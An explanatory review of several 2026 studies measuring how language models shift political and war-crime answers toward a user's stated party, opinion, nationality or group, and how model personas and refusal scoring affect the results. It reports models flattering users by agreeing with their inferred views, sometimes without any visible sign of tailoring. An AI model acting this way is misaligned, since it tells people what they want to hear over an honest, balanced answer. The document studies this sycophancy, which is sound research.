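A wrong answer to a science question is less helpful to any user, but it's harder to say what a good answer is when someone asks whether abortion should be legal or how serious a country's war crimes are. The assistant can state a view, decline to give one, or tell users what they probably already think. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much this last response, called accommodation, depends on the user's group. One of them also gave the model a political persona, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a test of in-group favoritism toward users.

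### How human ratings can teach agreement

Accommodation probably comes largely from post-training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on requests paired with good responses. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and people rank them. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

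Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user has said. Suppose a rater slightly prefers the answer that supports lower taxes when the user wants lower taxes, and the one that supports higher taxes when the user wants higher taxes. The reward model can predict both rankings from whether the answer matches the user's view, but not from the answer's politics alone. A language model trained to score well will then learn to agree with users in general, even if nobody intended it to.

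Other influences can strengthen or suppress this habit. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and a developer may add a system prompt or a filter that changes political answers. Some accommodation could come from pre-training, because people adjust their writing to their readers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that telling these sources apart would require testing the same model at successive stages of training.

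### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, political questions that pollsters had already put to Americans, so they could check whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. Before some questions, they added one sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

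| User | Share of the 500 most partisan questions answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the paper's main measure, the models moved about eight times as far toward the conservative user as toward the progressive one. But the models started closer to Democrats, so they had less room to move left. At the midpoints of the ranges above, the share rose by 15.5 points out of a possible 26.5 for the progressive user and fell by 45 out of a possible 73.5 for the conservative one. Both shifts are about 60% of the available room, so the imbalance doesn't show that models adjust their answers more readily to suit conservatives.

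Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models' answers to unlabeled questions already partly accommodate the asker. When they asked the models who was likely asking an unlabeled question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models predicted that this asker wanted the more Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative.

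This is suggestive, but a model may predict that people want the answer it treats as right. Another test by Törnberg and Schimmel makes their explanation less likely to account for most of the lean. When the asker was an "ordinary American" or a retiree, answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative Republican. If the models had mainly been tailoring their answers to an imagined academic, replacing the academic should have moved the answers more. Part of the lean is therefore probably a general preference that persists across users.

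Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that newer models also accommodate the user's politics. They measured how a user's biography changed the models' answers on a five-point scale. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open models. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. A biography that said the user was Black or had left school early changed these models' political answers very little unless it also stated the user's politics.

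Users can also reveal their politics through vocabulary. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed loaded terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", open models switched sides in 16.9% of cases and the three closed ones in 4.2%. Some of these switches may not be accommodation to the user's politics, because the two phrases also describe migrants differently.

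All these users were invented, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, about 90 requests each. They had two models explain political topics with and without a student's conversations, and the students rated how far each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini described the views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Tests that state the user's party in a single sentence therefore probably overstate the effect in ordinary use, where a model often has to guess the user's politics.

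### Six assistants, five topics

In September 2026, Timoneda tried a middle course, running 7,500 conversations between six systems and scripted users who revealed their views gradually. Each user opened with seven messages that revealed a randomly assigned position, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. For instance, a strongly conservative user wrote that life begins at conception and promised to vote only for candidates who would ban abortion entirely, then asked whether abortion should be legal.

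Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The last column shows the lowest and highest average scores among the five kinds of user, who range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | Refused to take a position on abortion | Range of average scores when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8–8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1–8.2 |
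| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7–8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1–4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | mixed |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | no answers |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted its answers toward each user's side, although it gave strongly conservative users a compromise rather than their own view. Gemma refused everyone. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave strongly liberal users answers slightly to the restrictive side of the middle. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, though some of those answers favored legal abortion, and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

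The users had stated opinions about abortion, so the systems could have been accommodating those opinions without inferring the user's group. Two later questions in the same conversations help to separate these explanations. The user asked the system to guess their overall ideology, and then asked whether people should have free access to guns. All six systems correctly ranked users from conservative to liberal, but only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's position on abortion.

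Two other topics had widely accepted answers. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, five systems gave answers close to the scientific consensus whenever they took a position, though Gemma took none in almost half of its answers to skeptics. The sixth, Grok, averaged 9.6 on a 10-point scale, where 10 is the consensus, when it knew nothing about the user, and 6.8 with strong skeptics. But its average also fell to 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the evidence, which accommodation can't explain.

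The final topic was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system accommodated its users. Claude, for example, averaged 4.5 with people who disliked pineapple on pizza and 8.2 with people who loved it. Timoneda concludes that the systems can accommodate users and that their restraint on politics is a policy. Either training or added rules could produce such a policy, and we can't tell which did from the conversations alone.

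### Why refusals have to count

Many earlier tests of political bias leave out refusals or score them as neutral. Timoneda shows that this can hide large differences between assistants. For example, one assistant might refuse every question, another might give everyone a balanced view, and a third might score 9 with liberals and 1 with conservatives. If a refusal counts as 5, all three average 5, although only the third answers the two groups differently.

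Scoring refusals as neutral also hides differences in who gets an answer. Claude's average on abortion stays near the middle for every kind of user, but one group is far more likely to get it to take a position. The same scoring hides a change between versions of Grok. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 had similar averages of 5.10 and 4.72. Among actual answers, the score for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed. The newer version had stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodated conservatives.

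Leaving refusals out causes a different problem, because the remaining answers may not be typical. DeepSeek's apparent accommodation on abortion, for example, rests on 178 answers. Timoneda replaced the refusals with the scores that would most weaken the result. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's accommodation survived this very harsh test. Under milder assumptions, only Claude's result failed.

Refusals in this experiment include replies that explain both sides without endorsing either. Some users may need such a reply, so a 92% refusal rate isn't necessarily poor service. But a refusal doesn't mean that the whole conversation was neutral. Before refusing, DeepSeek had replied to each user's opening statements, and by the last statement it had largely taken the user's side, with replies averaging 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

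### Wars and the user's nationality

A nationality implies much less about someone's opinions than a party label does. In *Poli-Bias* (August 2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues tested nationality with questions about war. They wrote 61 fictional incidents set in the future, with one country as the aggressor and another as the victim, then swapped the countries. Seven open models had to classify the crime, rate its severity or defend one side. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each pair of answers.

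The models treated some countries differently even when no user was described. In one incident, an army forces about 3,500 children from the other country's communities to fight. Mistral Small 3.2 discussed a possible charge of genocide when the army was Azerbaijan's and the children were Armenian, but not when the roles were reversed. Across all incidents and models, the judge found that answers favored Ukraine over Russia 176 times and Russia over Ukraine 28 times. These are general group preferences, because neither the model nor the user had a nationality. The judge may have added some bias. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from it in a smaller sample, Ukraine's share of the one-sided results fell from 82% to 72%.

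They then added a sentence identifying the user as a law student from either the aggressor country or the victim country. A model that accommodates the user should be gentler on the aggressor when the student comes from that country. Their index is the share of answer pairs that moved toward the user's country minus the share that moved away.

| Model | Toward the user's country | Away from it | Index |
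|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21% | 9% | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33% | 23% | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 7% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 20% | 0.03 |

The other three models scored 0.05 or 0.06, and only Qwen3.5-397B's result was statistically significant. The student's nationality changed many answers, but the changes went both ways and mostly canceled out, so counting changed answers alone would greatly overstate its importance. Answers changed about as much when compared with those for a law student of no stated nationality. Much of the change may therefore be the ordinary effect of altering a prompt.

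Two Qwen models were also gentler on the aggressor when the student came from the aggressor country than when the student's nationality was not stated (0.16 and 0.18 on the same index). No model became significantly harsher on the aggressor for a student from the victim's country. This pattern could reflect tact toward someone whose country is accused rather than agreement with that country's case.

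### A group description or a stated opinion?

Of these experiments, the one by Fu and colleagues is the most useful for separating the effect of group from the effect of opinion. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality rules bring 22% more new investment in renewable energy but raise manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%.

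Thirteen models commented on each item in up to 200 words. The prompt described the user's political group, included a first-person opinion from the user, did both, or did neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). The shift caused by the user information is the comment's score minus the score for the same item without that information.

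The groups were nine voter types from a 2021 Pew Research Center study. All 13 models moved toward the politics of the user's group, even when the user expressed no opinion. The table shows the gap between the rightward and leftward pulls for three of the models. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's opinion.

| Gap in points | Group only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
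| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Models that responded more strongly to the user's group tended to respond less to the user's stated opinions, with a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models. Kimi-K2.5 would have appeared highly resistant to accommodation in a test that used only stated opinions.

In the group condition, though, the descriptions contained much more than the group's name. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" calls them socially and economically conservative and mentions that they favor military strength over diplomacy. A model could apply these stated views to an economic or diplomatic question without any stereotype of its own. The prompt also told the model that it was preparing an analysis for a user with this background, which could imply a request to tailor it. Repeating the test with only the group's name, or only a user's church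 or home state, would show how much the models infer for themselves.

When the prompt contained both a group and an opinion, answers shifted much less than the sum of the shifts each caused alone. The combined shift averaged 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, against sums of 6.6 to 10.5. Fu and colleagues infer that once one signal has moved a model's answers, the other adds little. The calculation probably exaggerates the gap because it ignores the direction of each shift. Random variation between answers therefore counts as a shift, and adding two separate shifts counts it twice. The scale also ends at 10, which limits how far two signals together can push an answer.

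The user's group and stated opinion sometimes conflicted. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" gave a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. The models followed the group description over the user's own words, which is unlikely to please that user. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of these shifts because the three scoring models agreed less when both group and opinion were present.

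Users may also find it hard to notice when a model accommodates their group. The scoring models judged that 18% of answers treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt included no information about the user. This rose to 30% when the prompt included the user's group and 38% when it included the user's opinion. The prompt also forbade mentioning the user's identity in the answer, so a user would have had little sign that the model had tailored it.

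### Does a matching persona add anything?

An earlier benchmark, *GermanPartiesQA*, distinguished prompts in which the user declares an identity ("I am") from prompts that assign one to the model ("You are"). Fu and colleagues combined both kinds of prompt in the last part of their experiment, pairing left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas with users from the same three groups.

They then calculated how much of the variation in the models' political scores each factor explained:

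| Share of variation explained | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's persona | 24.9% | 11.2% | 21.2% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| User's group | 6.4% | 14.5% | 4.2% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| User's opinion | 5.7% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Particular combination of persona and user's group | 0.7% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Most of the remaining variation came from differences between individual dilemmas. The persona mattered more than the user's group in three models and slightly less in the other two. It mainly affected the model's starting position. In a separate analysis, having a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved the model. A model with a right-wing persona therefore gives more right-wing answers, but it still shifts toward its users about as much as a model with no persona, so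 personas are a poor remedy for accommodation.

Only the last row of the table bears on favoritism. It measures what the separate effects of the persona and the user's group, added together, don't explain. Fu and colleagues conclude from the small percentages that the two effects mostly just add together.

That describes the scores fairly, but the percentages understate the combination effect. Shares of variation are based on squared differences, so the square root of their ratio better compares the effects in points. For o4-mini, the square root of 4.2/14.5 is 0.54, so the combination effect was typically about half as large as the effect of the user's group. The figure is 0.67 for Llama and between 0.30 and 0.41 for the other three models.

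There is also a reason why a bias toward the persona's own group might barely show up in that row. Here are invented scores for two models, with negative numbers for left-wing answers:

| | No user described | Left-wing user | Right-wing user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, left-wing persona | −4 | −7 | −2 |
| Model 1, right-wing persona | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Model 2, left-wing persona | −4.5 | −7 | −2 |
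| Model 2, right-wing persona | 4.5 | 2 | 7 |

Model 1 moves 3 points toward a user who shares its persona's politics and 2 points toward one who doesn't. Model 2 moves 2.5 points toward either. Both models have the same four scores in the last two columns, and adding a persona effect of 4.5 points and a user effect of 2.5 gives exactly those scores. The combination effect is therefore zero for both models, even though Model 1 accommodates its own side more.

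Fu and colleagues also included centrist personas, centrist users and runs with no user described, so part of a bias like model 1's would appear in their last row. Most of it would still be counted under the separate effects of the persona and the user's group. Their analysis of how far users moved the models doesn't solve this problem, because it compares having a persona with having none, averaging over matching and non-matching users.

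The better comparison measures each persona's shift toward each user from the persona's own starting point, as the first column of the invented table does. Applying the crossed formula from the first section to these shifts gives (3 − 2 + 3 − 2)/2 = 1 point of extra accommodation for the persona's own group in model 1, and zero in model 2. Fu and colleagues plot the shift for every pairing of persona and user, but their reported tests don't make this comparison.

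The real combination effects could also have causes other than favoritism. A right-wing persona that already scores 8 has little room to move toward a right-wing user, which would make it look less accommodating to its own side. A centrist persona might move more easily toward any user's position. So in these five models, the pairing of persona and user matters somewhat beyond their separate effects, but it's unclear whether a match between them is the reason.

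### Agreement is not help

Even if a persona's answers clearly leaned further toward its group's views when the user belonged to the same group, this would show only that the model agrees more with its own side. A more conservative comment on air quality from a conservative persona doesn't necessarily serve a conservative user better. A factory owner deciding whether to buy new filters, for example, could get less help from a comment that plays down the benefits of air-quality rules than from a balanced one. Political scores also don't measure whether the model checks its facts, notices distress or makes an effort with a difficult request.

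Other studies measure performance on practical tasks but focus on either the user or the model's persona. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) varies the user. It has computer-operating agents attempt 74 tasks on behalf of domain experts, older adults, young adults and practical people with a deadline, and measures task completion and user satisfaction. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) varies the model's persona, comparing two engineers, a research librarian and no persona on 12 programming tasks. If anyone has tested combinations of the model's group and the user's group and measured the help given, the result is not well known.

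The experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could use the Christian and Hindu pairings from the first section and choose requests with checkable results, such as fixing a program or finding out which benefits a family can claim. The right answer shouldn't depend on religion, so that agreeing with the user can't be mistaken for helping. Refusals would count as failures to help, and a run with no persona would show whether adopting any religious identity makes the model worse at the task for all users.
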